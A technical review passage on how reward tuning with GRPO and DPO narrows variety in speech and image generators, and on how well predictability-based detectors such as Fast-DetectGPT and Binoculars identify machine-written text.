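Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, built a Korean voice for call centres. They trained an open speech model on about 36,000 hours of Korean speech, then fine-tuned it on 18 hours of one woman talking with customers. Finally, they tuned it on 1.6 million texts with automatic rewards, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several outputs for each prompt, scores them, and makes those that beat the group's average more likely. The score combined a speech recogniser's share of wrong characters with its average surprisal, and did not measure pitch or phrasing.

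The character error rate fell from 2.90% to 2.20%, but pitch varied less and the voice's Elo rating, based on listeners' choices between pairs of recordings, fell from 1150 to 754. With that gap, listeners should prefer the original voice about 91% of the time.

Shin and colleagues did not test why accuracy and flat pitch went together. A flat reading may be slightly easier to transcribe, and reward tuning can make a generator almost always choose an option that has a slight advantage. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* that speech generators also tend to slow down when developers reward recognition accuracy.

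Shin and colleagues then tried adding a reward for sounding like the target speaker. Separately, they tried three rounds of DPO, each using 200 new pairs of recordings in which people had picked the more natural one.

| Voice | Character error rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward tuning | 2.90% | 1150 |
| Transcription reward | 2.20% | 754 |
| Transcription and speaker-similarity reward | 42.63% | 879 |
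| DPO, round one | 5.80% | 1097 |
| DPO, round two | 3.60% | 1190 |
| DPO, round three | 3.30% | 1064 |

The speaker-similarity reward made training unstable, and the model often failed to stop at the end of a sentence.

Shin and colleagues say DPO restored the lost prosody, but they started DPO from the voice as it was before reward tuning flattened it. Rounds one and three scored below that starting voice, and all three rounds had higher error rates than it did. The researchers suggest that round two did best because later rounds had less left to learn. That could explain a plateau, but not a fall of 126 points.

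Round two's 40-point lead over the starting voice is also small. The 27 listeners cast 596 votes on recordings of 50 test sentences. If the votes were spread evenly over the nine rated voices, each voice was in about 130 comparisons, and its rating has a standard error of roughly 30 points. The lead is then about one standard error of the difference between two such ratings. The 396-point fall after transcription tuning is far too large to be chance.

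The evidence on pitch is weaker. Shin and colleagues plotted the distribution of pitch before and after tuning with the transcription reward, but they gave no number for the change and left out the DPO voices. The claim that DPO restored pitch variation therefore depends on the ratings. An overall distribution also can't show whether each sentence became flatter or the sentences became more alike.

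They conclude that the problem lies in the reward, not the training method. That is plausible, but the successful voice used a different reward and a different training method, and it had far less training (two rounds of 200 comparisons, against 1.6 million texts). A cleaner test would keep GRPO and change only the reward.

### Rewarding prosody directly

Gao and colleagues came close to that test with CosyVoice2, an open speech generator. They began with a reward for recognition accuracy and added a penalty for recordings much longer or shorter than the group's median. They then added a reward with two parts, one for output diversity, based on how much a recording's token sequence differed from the rest of the group, and one for within-item variation, based on the standard deviation of pitch within a recording.

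The diversity reward slightly reduced accuracy. Word error rates rose from 3.33% to 3.41% in Chinese and from 5.28% to 5.58% in English, though both stayed below the untuned model's 4.28% and 6.07%. Gao and colleagues say this version did best with listeners, but they report no ratings or pitch measurements.

Other developers have reached similar conclusions. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) warns that rewarding only word accuracy typically produces flat speech, while rewarding only style often makes the words less accurate. It uses a style reward that drops to zero when too many characters are wrong. The reward for *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) combines accuracy, duration, diversity and prosody. The diversity part is meant to discourage "mechanical collapse".

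*EmphTTS* (Li, Silas and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a specific feature of prosody, emphasis on the right word. The reward combined transcription accuracy, similarity to the speaker, and how well a program could locate the emphasised words. The researchers tuned only the component that sets how long a sentence lasts and did not change the network that produces the sound.

On 903 test sentences, a second program scored how well the emphasis matched the intended words, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reward tuning raised the score from 0.67 to 0.75 and lowered the word error rate from 4.52% to 3.25%. Slower speech alone doesn't explain the gain, because a version that spoke at 90% speed scored 0.71. Listeners preferred the tuned system's emphasis to the same system's before tuning by 43.7% to 30.0%, with the rest undecided. They did not clearly prefer it to a version without the duration component (35.5%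 to 32.5%).

The experiment shows that GRPO can improve prosody when the reward measures it. It doesn't show that a better reward prevents flat pitch, because Li, Silas and colleagues did not measure the spread of pitch, and they left the sound network unchanged, which limited how far pitch could flatten.

### How reward tuning narrows an image generator

For reward tuning, developers add randomness to the steps by which an image generator turns noise into a picture. At each step, the network predicts the next state of the picture and software adds a fixed amount of noise. In GRPO, the generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt, and a reward model scores each picture. PickScore and HPSv2, two common reward models, were trained on people's choices between generated pictures.

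If picture i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes the steps that led to a positive advantage more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation makes tiny differences in score count as much as large ones. Four pictures that score 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 and four that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 both get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Even when every picture is good, training favours some over others.

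The DiverseGRPO paper by Liu, Huang and colleagues describes the effect with an equation from evolutionary theory. If a kind of picture makes up a share wₖ of the output and has average reward r̄ₖ, then

dwₖ/dt = wₖ(r̄ₖ − r̄),

where r̄ is the average over all kinds. The ratio between two kinds therefore grows as exp((r̄₁ − r̄₂)t). If frontal portraits average 0.85 and side views 0.80, and both start equally common, frontal portraits are about 148 times as common by t = 100. Two kinds with equal rewards keep their shares. This equation leaves out the tendency that Sinha and colleagues described, in which the more common of two equally rewarded answers pulls ahead.

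A KL penalty should slow this narrowing, but its usual form is weakest in the early steps, which settle much of the layout. At each step, the penalty is the squared difference between the tuned and original networks' predictions, divided by twice the variance of the added noise. The noise is strongest in the early steps. If it is ten times as strong in an early step as in a late one, the same change to the prediction is penalized a hundredth as much. DiverseGRPO applies the penalty only in the first few steps, without the division.

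### How much variety the diversity terms recover

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, compared image generators before and after reward tuning and proposed a remedy called DRIFT. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and made 40 pictures for each of 40 prompts. DRIFT gives each picture a bonus for its distance from the others in its group and adds noise to the prompt's embedding during training. It also makes twice as many pictures as it needs and trains only on a subset that resemble one another. The researchers argue that this selection removes extreme rewards that would otherwise narrow the model faster.

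The table shows their results with PickScore as the reward. Plain GRPO reduced variety, and the last column gives the share of that loss that DRIFT recovered.

| Model and measure | Before tuning | Plain GRPO | DRIFT | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, DreamSim distance | 0.748 | 0.380 | 0.570 | 52% |
| SD 1.5, CLIP distance | 0.268 | 0.111 | 0.143 | 20% |
| SD 1.5, Vendi Score | 79.0 | 36.9 | 44.9 | 19% |
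| SD 1.5, recall | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 12% |
| SD 3.5 Medium, DreamSim distance | 0.647 | 0.376 | 0.469 | 34% |
| SD 3.5 Medium, CLIP distance | 0.213 | 0.097 | 0.124 | 23% |
| SD 3.5 Medium, Vendi Score | 72.7 | 36.2 | 44.0 | 21% |
| SD 3.5 Medium, recall | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 11% |

DreamSim and CLIP distances compare pictures made from the same prompt. The Vendi Score must also cover pictures from different prompts, because it reaches 79 and a set of 40 pictures can score at most 40. Recall measures how much of the original model's range the tuned model still covers, so a change of style lowers it even if the pictures remain varied.

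DRIFT did best on DreamSim, but its training bonus uses that measure, so the other measures give a fairer estimate. On those, it recovered between 11% and 23% of the loss. An ordinary KL penalty did less, raising the DreamSim distance from 0.380 to 0.415 on the older model and from 0.376 to 0.401 on the newer one.

The diversity terms did not lower reward compared with plain GRPO. On the newer model, PickScore (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.17 before tuning, 0.74 after GRPO and 0.91 after DRIFT. However, Liu, Li and colleagues compared diversity at matched reward and reward at matched diversity, and report both in the same table, so the two gains may come from different checkpoints rather than a single model. Generating the extra images also lengthened training by about 28%.

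DiverseGRPO produced more varied images than GRPO without a KL penalty, at almost the same reward. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and PickScore, for example, the DreamSim distance rose by about 19%, from 0.128 to 0.152, and the reward rose from 0.881 to 0.884. The DiverseGRPO paper gives no DreamSim distance for the model before tuning, so it doesn't show how much diversity was lost under GRPO. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* reports a separate test of DiverseGRPO with the same model and reward. It found a gain of 17%, which restored 23% of the diversity lost under plain GRPO.

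### Tuning for attractive pictures

Some developers use an aesthetic predictor, a program that scores how attractive a picture is. Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, 2025) used one to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 40 prompts that named animals. They measured diversity with LPIPS, which compares pictures by their features in a vision network. They used ImageReward, a separate predictor of human preference, to check whether the pictures still suited the prompts.

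| Method | Aesthetic score | LPIPS diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO, reinforcement learning | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT, which follows the reward's gradient | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV, their method | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with a KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS, search without tuning | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

Lee and colleagues took the DDPO and DRaFT results from the last checkpoint before the pictures broke down, so longer training would have made both look worse. DAV searches for varied, high-scoring pictures and then trains the model on them by maximum likelihood, which penalises leaving out groups of outputs. It lost about two-thirds as much diversity as DRaFT while reaching a higher aesthetic score. Adding the KL penalty recovered another 0.05 of diversity and lowered the aesthetic score by about one point. DAS,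 which searches while making each picture and never changes the model's weights, lost no measurable diversity, although it needs more computation per picture.

So models that gain similar rewards can lose different amounts of diversity. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared two methods with almost equal aesthetic scores, 7.80 and 7.87, but DreamSim diversities of 0.24 and 0.53. Both methods penalised departures from the original model. The more diverse one, which was their own, also gave the early steps less weight and reused pictures from earlier in training. The other method's ImageReward score was −1.69, compared with 1.14 for theirs, so its pictures had also drifted away from what people wanted. *iADD* (2026) likewise links naive reward tuning to both mode collapse and a general loss of quality.

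The choice of reward matters for images as it does for speech. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) notes that GenEval, a reward that relies on an object detector, favours simple, unambiguous pictures that the detector can easily recognise. A speech recogniser may similarly reward a clear but level voice. Developers can also reward more variation within each picture. Lee and colleagues tuned models to make pictures harder to compress, which favours fine detail, but such a model could still draw nearly the same picture every time.

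### Why entropy means something different for images

The entropy of a language model's next-token probabilities falls as they concentrate on fewer tokens, so developers often reward high entropy to try to preserve diversity. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the equivalent quantity for flow-matching image generators doesn't change during reward tuning, even as the images become more alike.

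At each step, the next state of the picture follows a bell curve. The network sets its centre, and the noise schedule sets its width. For d values with noise variance s², the entropy of the step is

H = (d/2) log(2πe s²).

Training changes the centre, which does not appear in the formula. Adding up the steps doesn't help, because each term is constant.

Variety can disappear even when the entropy of a generation step stays the same. Suppose a step multiplies a random number with variance 1 by a, then adds noise with variance 0.01. The result has variance 1.01 if a = 1 but only 0.01 if a = 0, yet the step has the same entropy in both cases because the added noise is the same. Reward tuning can similarly move many different starting points towards the same picture.

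Tan and colleagues confirmed this in training, where entropy stayed nearly constant while diversity fell in the features that the reward model uses. They propose measuring entropy in those features and either rewarding it or keeping it close to the entropy of a more varied representation.

### Can the three media be compared?

Developers typically tune text, speech and image generators with the same objective, a reward minus a KL penalty, so theory predicts the same kind of narrowing in all three when the penalty is weak. The experiments also find narrowing, but they measure different things.

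| Medium | What developers rewarded | What researchers measured | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, Olmo 3 Instruct | Preferred answers, through DPO | Distance between answers to one prompt | 39% of the base model's level, down from 62% before DPO |
| Speech, Shin and colleagues | Accurate transcription | Spread of pitch values | Narrower, with no figure |
| Images, Liu, Li and colleagues | A learned preference score | Distance between pictures from one prompt | 46% to 58% of the level before tuning |

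The image row covers the DreamSim and CLIP distances for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Measured by recall, the same model kept only 7%, so the choice of measure within one experiment matters more than the difference between the text and image rows. Measures with the same name can also give different results. After plain GRPO with the same reward, the model had a DreamSim distance of 0.128 in the DiverseGRPO paper and 0.376 in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, which used different prompts and computed the distance differently.

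The measurements also differ in scale. The image distances in the table are squared. For embeddings of length 1, squared distance is twice the cosine distance used for text, so percentage changes in the two are on the same scale. Researchers usually report the spread of pitch as a standard deviation, which isn't squared. A model that keeps 58% of the squared distance between its pictures keeps about 76% of the ordinary distance, so a change in pitch spread should be compared with the loss of about 24%, not 42%.

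The starting points also differ. In Olmo 3, most of the loss of variety came during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on a reward. None of these speech or image experiments measured variety before and after that stage, so they can't show whether the same is true of speech and image generators. Liu, Li and colleagues tuned the older image model on just 45 animal names, a much narrower set of prompts than a general chatbot is tuned on.

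Comparing each tuned model with human work on the same prompts would give the three media a common reference point. Of these tuning experiments, only the one that continued *New Yorker* stories made this comparison, and after DPO its model had about half the human variance in style. Shin and colleagues had 18 hours of their speaker's real voice but did not report how much her pitch varied.

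## How detectors use predictability, and how well they work

Most chatbots have gone through tuning that tends to make their output less varied, and many detectors try to use this by measuring how predictable a text is to a language model. These detectors can work well when that model resembles the one that wrote the text. When an unknown model wrote the text in response to an instruction, some of the best-known detectors do little better than guessing, and simply averaging the text's entropy works better. Researchers disagree about whether predictability varies more within human text or within machine text, mostly because they measure different things.

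### A cutoff on perplexity

The simplest method runs a text through a language model, the evaluator, and flags it if its perplexity is below a cutoff. Perplexity is 2^I, where I is the average surprisal in bits, so ranking texts by either one gives the same AUROC. *DetectGPT* (2023) described a cutoff on average log probability as the most common way to detect machine text without training a classifier.

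Perplexity cutoffs still work on some machine text. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) tested them on ChatGPT's answers to questions from five domains and on plain-language explanations by Mistral-7B, pairing both with human answers of similar length. With five small, older evaluators, AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.93, and the best cutoff classified 82% to 89% of texts correctly. Under GPT-2 XL, the largest evaluator, median perplexity was 26.4 for the human answers and 6.4 for ChatGPT's. For the explanations, it was 25.1 for the human texts and 10.0 for Mistral's. Mistral wrote at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, settings that make any model's text more predictable.

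Machine text isn't always more predictable than human text, though. Sun, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Settles Down*, applied the same method to MAGE, a benchmark with text from many generators, using Llama 3 8B as the evaluator. The AUROC was 0.93 for text from LLaMA models but 0.31 for OPT models and 0.21 for EleutherAI's. An AUROC of 0.21 means that when a human text was compared with an EleutherAI text, the EleutherAI text was usually less predictable. A user who didn't know which model might have written a text couldn't know whether high predictability pointed to a machine or a human.

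*Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that a mathematician's proof, a schoolchild's exam answer and a novelist's fifteenth draft don't come from one stable source. Low perplexity is therefore evidence of machine generation only relative to the human writing chosen for comparison, and a cutoff that suits one group of writers can wrongly flag another.

### Comparing a text with its alternatives

A text about an obscure subject may have high perplexity whoever wrote it. *DetectGPT* tries to remove this effect by comparing the text with slightly altered versions of itself. A second model masks some words and fills in replacements, and the evaluator scores every version. If x̃₁ to x̃ₖ are the rewrites, the score is

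d(x) = log p(x) − (1/k) Σ log p(x̃ⱼ).

The idea is that a model tends to choose phrasings to which it assigns high probability, so most changes make its text less probable. A person's phrasing isn't tied to the model's probabilities, so a change may make it more or less probable. Suppose a machine passage has a log probability of −60 bits and three rewrites have −66, −64 and −68. The score is the original's log probability minus the rewrites' average, which is 6. If a human passage has −80 and its rewrites have −78, −83 and −79, the score is 0, although the human passage is much less probable than the machine passage.

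This is slow, because the evaluator has to process every rewrite in full. Fast-DetectGPT replaces the rewrites with a calculation at each token. A language model already supplies the probabilities of all the alternative tokens, so software can work out their average score exactly without drawing any of them. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, write the method for two evaluators, one that supplies the alternatives (p₁) and one that scores them (p₂). At position i, the alternatives have an average score and a variance of

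μᵢ = Σ p₁(v) log p₂(v) and σᵢ² = Σ p₁(v) (log p₂(v) − μᵢ)²,

where the sums run over every token v in the vocabulary. The detector's score is

Σ (log p₂(xᵢ) − μᵢ) / √(Σ σᵢ²).

The four candidate tokens in the earlier entropy example have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. If the same model is used in both roles, the expected surprisal is 1.75 bits and its variance is 0.6875. If this choice comes up 100 times and the text always contains the top token, the surprisal is 1 bit each time. The numerator is then 100 × (1.75 − 1) = 75, the denominator is √(100 × 0.6875) ≈ 8.3, and the score is about 9. Text drawn from the model by plain sampling scores about 0 on average, and text by a writer who often picks unlikely words scores below 0.

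The numerator has a simpler form. It equals L × (H − I), where L is the number of tokens, I is the average surprisal under p₂ and H is the average cross-entropy,

H = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ p₁(v) log p₂(v).

Cross-entropy is the average surprisal that p₂ assigns to tokens drawn from p₁. With a single model it equals the entropy, so Fast-DetectGPT measures the same gap between surprisal and entropy that Cozzolino and colleagues use for images. Dividing by the square root adds almost nothing. When Wang and colleagues skipped this step, the average AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.722 in one test and stayed at 0.515 in another.

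### The Binoculars ratio

Binoculars uses the same two quantities but divides them. Its ratio is

B = I / H,

and a low ratio suggests machine text. The reason for dividing is that a detector almost never has the prompt. If someone asks a chatbot for a poem about Belgian tax law in the voice of a pirate, the poem will be full of words that look surprising to an evaluator that has not seen the request. But the odd context also makes the evaluators less certain about what comes next, which raises the cross-entropy.

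Suppose an ordinary machine text has a surprisal of 2 bits and a cross-entropy of 2.5, the pirate poem has 4 and 5, and a human text has 3.6 and 3.6. A cutoff of 3 bits on surprisal would catch the ordinary machine text and miss the poem. The ratios of surprisal to cross-entropy are 0.8, 0.8 and 1, so a cutoff of 0.9 sorts all three correctly. Real corrections are less exact, because the cross-entropy at each position depends only on the words before it. The first mention of a pirate raises the surprisal immediately but can raise the cross-entropy only from the next token onwards.

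Detectors built on these ideas outperformed plain averages of surprisal or entropy when models continued a human text, and much of their reputation comes from such tests. But people mostly give chatbots instructions, and the older results are a poor guide to how well detectors work on the responses.

### What instructions do to these detectors

Wang and colleagues tested this with seven collections of human writing, covering news, encyclopedia articles, stories, general questions and medical questions. Five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 119 billion parameters wrote on the same material. For news and encyclopedia articles, each model received the first 30 tokens of the human text and an instruction to continue it for about 150 words. For the rest, it received the question or story prompt. The detectors received only the resulting text, and the researchers cut each pair of human and machine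 texts to the same number of tokens. The evaluator was a Qwen3.5 model with only two billion parameters, and the two-model detectors used its base and instruction-tuned versions.

The table gives the AUROC averaged over all seven collections and for two of them individually. The last column shows the results when the detector used the model that wrote the text as its evaluator, which was possible for four of the five models.

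| Detector | Average | General questions | Medical questions | Average, writer known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.588 | 0.531 | 0.449 | 0.760 |
| Binoculars | 0.599 | 0.551 | 0.452 | 0.900 |
| Average surprisal | 0.772 | 0.902 | 0.600 | 0.838 |
| Average entropy | 0.812 | 0.929 | 0.703 | 0.740 |
| Entropy swings | 0.597 | 0.461 | 0.412 | 0.404 |
| Entropy swings relative to average entropy | 0.871 | 0.974 | 0.563 | 0.727 |

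Wang and colleagues had one model, Olmo 3.1 32B, continue the same human openings with and without an instruction, to isolate the instruction's effect. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.715 without the instruction to 0.515 with it.

The decomposition above explains why. With an instruction, the machine text's surprisal stayed about the same on most collections, but its cross-entropy fell. In the earlier example, the ordinary machine text had a surprisal of 2 bits and a cross-entropy of 2.5. If the cross-entropy drops to 2.1, the ratio rises from 0.8 to 0.95, close to the human text's 1, and Fast-DetectGPT's gap shrinks from 0.5 bits per token to 0.1.

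Cross-entropy is the sum of p₁'s entropy and the divergence between the two evaluators, so it can fall because p₁ is more certain or because the evaluators agree more. Both happened on one of the news collections. Closer agreement accounted for most of the drop on the other news collection and one set of encyclopedia articles, while lower entropy accounted for most of it on the other set of articles and the general questions. Surprisal rose only on the stories, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the hidden prompt producing more diverse stories.

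Low entropy is itself a clue that text is machine-generated, but it weakens the Binoculars ratio. The ratio divides by a quantity that is lower for instructed machine text, which removes part of the difference between machine and human text. The plain average of entropy keeps that difference and reaches 0.812.

Detectors that generate new text for comparison did worst. LastDE, which tracks how probabilities change through a text, scored 0.762 by itself, but a version that also calibrates the score against fresh samples from the evaluator scored 0.464. The evaluator draws those samples without the instruction, so they drift away from what the writer model was asked to produce. This affects the detector even when it has the right model, in which case the calibrated version scored only 0.418.

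Another method compares the probabilities that a tuned model and its base model assign to a text. This might work because, by the formula for reward tuning given earlier, β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) equals the reward for y minus a constant. A text that is much more probable under the tuned model than under the base model is therefore one that the tuning favoured. The method averaged 0.761. It did well on text from Gemma and Qwen models (0.887 and 0.895) and much less well on text from Olmo and Mistral models (between 0.658 and 0.698). The evaluators were Qwen models, so the uneven results may reflect differences in what each developer's tuning favours.

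### The choice of evaluator

The collapse of the two-model detectors on instructed text depends on which model is the evaluator. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on Olmo 3.1 32B's output with nine evaluators. With Falcon-7B, an older model, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.825 and Binoculars 0.827, compared with 0.602 for relative entropy swings and 0.414 for average entropy. With Gemma 4 31B, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.230, so it ranked most pairs the wrong way round.

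Averaged over all nine evaluators, relative swings scored 0.798, entropy 0.754, Binoculars 0.611 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.514, and relative swings came first with seven of the nine. That is an advantage for someone who has to pick an evaluator blindly, but the Falcon result weakens the claim that two-model detectors fail because of something in the text. The evaluator's size mattered less than its family.

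The ranking changes again when the writer model is known. Binoculars then reaches 0.900, because the tuned evaluator assigns its own text very high probabilities, and the base model's are lower. The writer model is rarely available outside a laboratory, since developers of the strongest commercial models don't publish the weights.

Results on other benchmarks fall in between. On MAGE, which mixes subjects and generators, *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) reports 0.70 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.71 for Binoculars. Baidya and colleagues tried a simpler score, the difference between the log probabilities from a large and a small model. It got 0.69 on Mistral's explanations and 0.50 on ChatGPT's answers, where plain perplexity had worked well.

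### Irregular surprisal as a sign of human writing

All the scores so far are averages over a whole text. Several detectors instead measure how much surprisal varies from token to token. They start from the uniform information density hypothesis in psycholinguistics, the idea that people prefer to spread information evenly and avoid sudden bursts that would be hard to follow.

Venkatraman, Uchendu and Lee (2023), in *GPT-who*, turned the hypothesis into measurements. With uₜ for the surprisal of token t and μ for the average, they compute the variance and the average change between neighbouring tokens,

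(1/L) Σ (uₜ − μ)² and (1/(L − 1)) Σ |uₜ − uₜ₋₁|,

along with the average squared change. A perfectly even text scores 0 on all of them. Human text was generally *less* even than machine text, and human texts also differed more from one another in how even they were.

A simple classifier that used only the average surprisal and the three measures of evenness did poorly at separating human text from that of 19 older generators, with an average F1 score of 0.65. (F1 combines the share of machine texts caught with the share of flags that are correct.) Adding the surprisal values from the most even and the least even stretch of 20 tokens raised the score to 0.88. Because the classifier learns from labelled examples, it can use any pattern in those stretches, including one in which machine text is less even than human text.

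Basani and Chen argue more explicitly that irregularity marks human writing. They say language models follow the uniform ideal too strictly, while people break it with unexpected words and changes of style. When scored with GPT-2, 200 human essays had a higher average surprisal and a higher variance than 200 essays by GPT-4 Turbo. Basani and Chen's detector, DivEye, summarises each text in nine numbers. Four describe the distribution of surprisal, two its changes from token to token, and three the changes in those changes. The average change can hold only a little information, because the intermediate values cancel and leave the difference in surprisal between the last token and the first, divided by the text's length.

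DivEye reached an AUROC of 0.984 on RAID, a benchmark with 12 generators, compared with 0.844 for Binoculars. DivEye had an advantage in this comparison because it trains a classifier on labelled texts from the same benchmark and Binoculars does not. On MAGE, DivEye scored 0.88 across mixed subjects and generators, and 0.86 on text from a generator absent from its training data.

Sun and colleagues analysed more than 120,000 texts and found that surprisal fluctuates less as a text goes on, and that the fluctuations shrink faster in machine text. They call this late-stage volatility decay. On EvoBench, a benchmark of text from GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and other model families, the average change in surprisal between neighbouring tokens fell by 9.6% from the first half of a text to the second in human text, and by 27.1% in machine text. In the second half, surprisal fluctuated 31% to 32% less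 in machine text than in human text on EvoBench, and 24% to 25% less on MAGE.

The detector needs no training. It takes the second half of a text and adds two numbers: the standard deviation of the changes between neighbouring tokens, and the average standard deviation within a moving window of 20 tokens. A low total suggests machine text. On EvoBench, its AUROC was 0.834, compared with 0.799 for Fast-DetectGPT. On MAGE, it was 0.716, compared with 0.697. The same calculation on the first half of each text gave 0.636 on EvoBench and 0.680 on MAGE. Most scores below 0.70 came from texts shorter than 100 tokens.

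Sun and colleagues' results on newer models suggest that the pattern is not intrinsic to writing one token at a time with a growing context constraining each choice, although they describe it that way. Among 13 models released in late 2024 and early 2025, the ordinary ones mostly showed a gap of 23% to 43% in the second half. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 13% to 18%. For one of them, DeepSeek-R1, the change between neighbouring tokens declined by 10.9% through the text, close to the 10.0% decline in the human texts used for comparison. DeepSeek-R1 also writes one token at a time, so the cause must lie partly in how developers train the models.

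### Sharper entropy swings in machine text

Wang and colleagues start from the same hypothesis but reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They argue that people do write evenly, whereas a language model moves between predictable stretches and a few "forking" points, such as "however" or "thus", where the text could go several ways. Predictability should therefore vary more sharply in machine text.

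The raw and relative measures both capture swings in entropy, the evaluator's uncertainty before each token appears. A peak is any position where entropy is higher than at both neighbours. Its prominence is its height above the higher of the two valleys that separate it from taller peaks on either side (or from the ends of the text). The raw measure is the sum of the prominences divided by the number of tokens, and the relative measure is the raw measure divided by the text's average entropy.

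The 0.871 in the table is for the relative measure, and Wang and colleagues present it as evidence that machine text has sharper swings than human text. But the difference isn't reliable in absolute terms. The raw measure scores 0.597, barely above chance. On general questions it scores 0.461, which means the human answers had slightly larger swings, and with the writer model as evaluator it falls to 0.404.

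Most of the relative measure's success comes from dividing by average entropy. Suppose entropy alternates between 2 and 4 bits in a human text, and between 0.5 and 2.5 bits in a machine text. Both swing by 2 bits, but the averages are 3 and 1.5, so the machine text's swings are twice as large relative to its average. If every text had identical raw swings, the relative measure would rank the texts exactly as average entropy does, with an AUROC of 0.812. The swings account for the remaining rise to 0.871, a useful but much smaller contribution.

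On medical questions, the relative measure (0.563) did worse than plain entropy (0.703). Those answers were about 33 tokens long, too short to contain many peaks. Wang and colleagues add that dense technical vocabulary makes entropy swing in human answers as it does in machine text.

### Why both results can hold

Entropy measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word, and surprisal measures how unlikely the actual next word was under the model. After "The capital of France is", the model is nearly certain of the next word, so entropy is low. If the writer continues with "exhausting" instead of "Paris", surprisal is very high, but entropy at that position is the same. Surprisal swings depend on the writer's word choices as well as the context, so a person who makes odd choices can have large surprisal swings and ordinary entropy swings.

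Sun and colleagues' results support this distinction. When they replaced surprisal with entropy in their detector, AUROC fell from 0.834 to 0.535 on EvoBench and from 0.716 to 0.552 on MAGE. The raw measure was also weak in Wang and colleagues' test, although the two teams used different evaluators, texts and formulas.

| Measurement | Divided by the text's average? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of surprisal, Venkatraman and colleagues | No | Higher in human text for most generators |
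| Variance of surprisal, Basani and Chen | No | Higher in human essays |
| Surprisal swings in the second half, Sun and colleagues | No | Higher in human text |
| Entropy swings in the second half, Sun and colleagues | No | Almost no difference |
| Entropy peaks, Wang and colleagues | No | Little difference, and the direction depends on the evaluator |
| Entropy peaks, Wang and colleagues | Yes | Higher in machine text |

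The second column matters as much as the first. Rare words raise both the average surprisal and its variance, so the two tend to move together. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) divides tokens into a "head" of likely choices and a "tail" of unlikely ones, and argues that people enter the tail more often. If a share γ of tokens comes from the tail, the law of total variance gives

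σ² = (1 − γ)σ²_head + γσ²_tail + γ(1 − γ)(μ_tail − μ_head)²,

where each μ is an average surprisal.

Suppose the surprisal of head tokens averages 1 bit with a variance of 1, and that of tail tokens averages 9 bits with a variance of 4. If people use the tail 10% of the time and a model 4%, the variance is 7.06 for the human text and 3.58 for the machine text, so the machine text's standard deviation is 29% lower. Its average surprisal is 27% lower, at 1.32 bits against 1.8, so the ratio of standard deviation to average is nearly the same in both texts. A difference only in how often writers choose unlikely words can therefore produce a clear gap in the standard deviation of surprisal but almost none in that ratio.

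Human and machine-generated texts differ most in their unlikely words. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) compared human-written news text with text generated by Llama 3 8B. Among the low-probability tokens, about 15% of the total, the machine's tokens were on average 9.69 times as probable as the human ones.

Median perplexities from Baidya and colleagues, converted to bits, suggest that average surprisal was roughly 21% to 44% lower in machine text than in human text, depending on the evaluator and the collection. Sun and colleagues found that surprisal swings were 24% to 32% smaller in machine text. The texts and evaluators differ, so the ranges can't be combined into one figure, but they overlap enough that surprisal swings relative to average surprisal might be equal in human and machine text, or even larger in machine text. Measuring both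 average surprisal and its swings on the same texts would settle the question.

Raw variation in surprisal still adds useful information to the average. Sun and colleagues' detector scored 0.834 on EvoBench, compared with 0.774 for a likelihood cutoff, and 0.716 on MAGE, compared with 0.568. Baidya and colleagues found that a relative measure, the standard deviation of sentence-level perplexity divided by its average, was one of the two most useful features in a classifier with more than 60. Variation within a text therefore helps detection, but a detector that flags "low variation" without specifying the measure could flag the wrong group.

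### Traces of sampling and context

Some detectors look for side effects of how software draws tokens. *TempTest* (Kempton, Burrell and Cheverall, 2025) targets a defect in how temperature and top-k sampling rescale probabilities. The temperature formula given earlier divides by a sum that differs at every position.

In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.5 raised a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.66 when the alternatives had probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. If the only alternative also has a probability of 0.5, the token's probability stays at 0.5. This rescaling, which human writers don't apply, can make two tokens that were equally likely under the original model unequally likely, depending on the alternatives to each.

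This approach can work even when machine text is no more predictable than human text. A temperature above 1 makes text more varied, but it also rescales the probabilities and so leaves a trace. Sampling at a temperature of 1 with no cutoff leaves no such trace.

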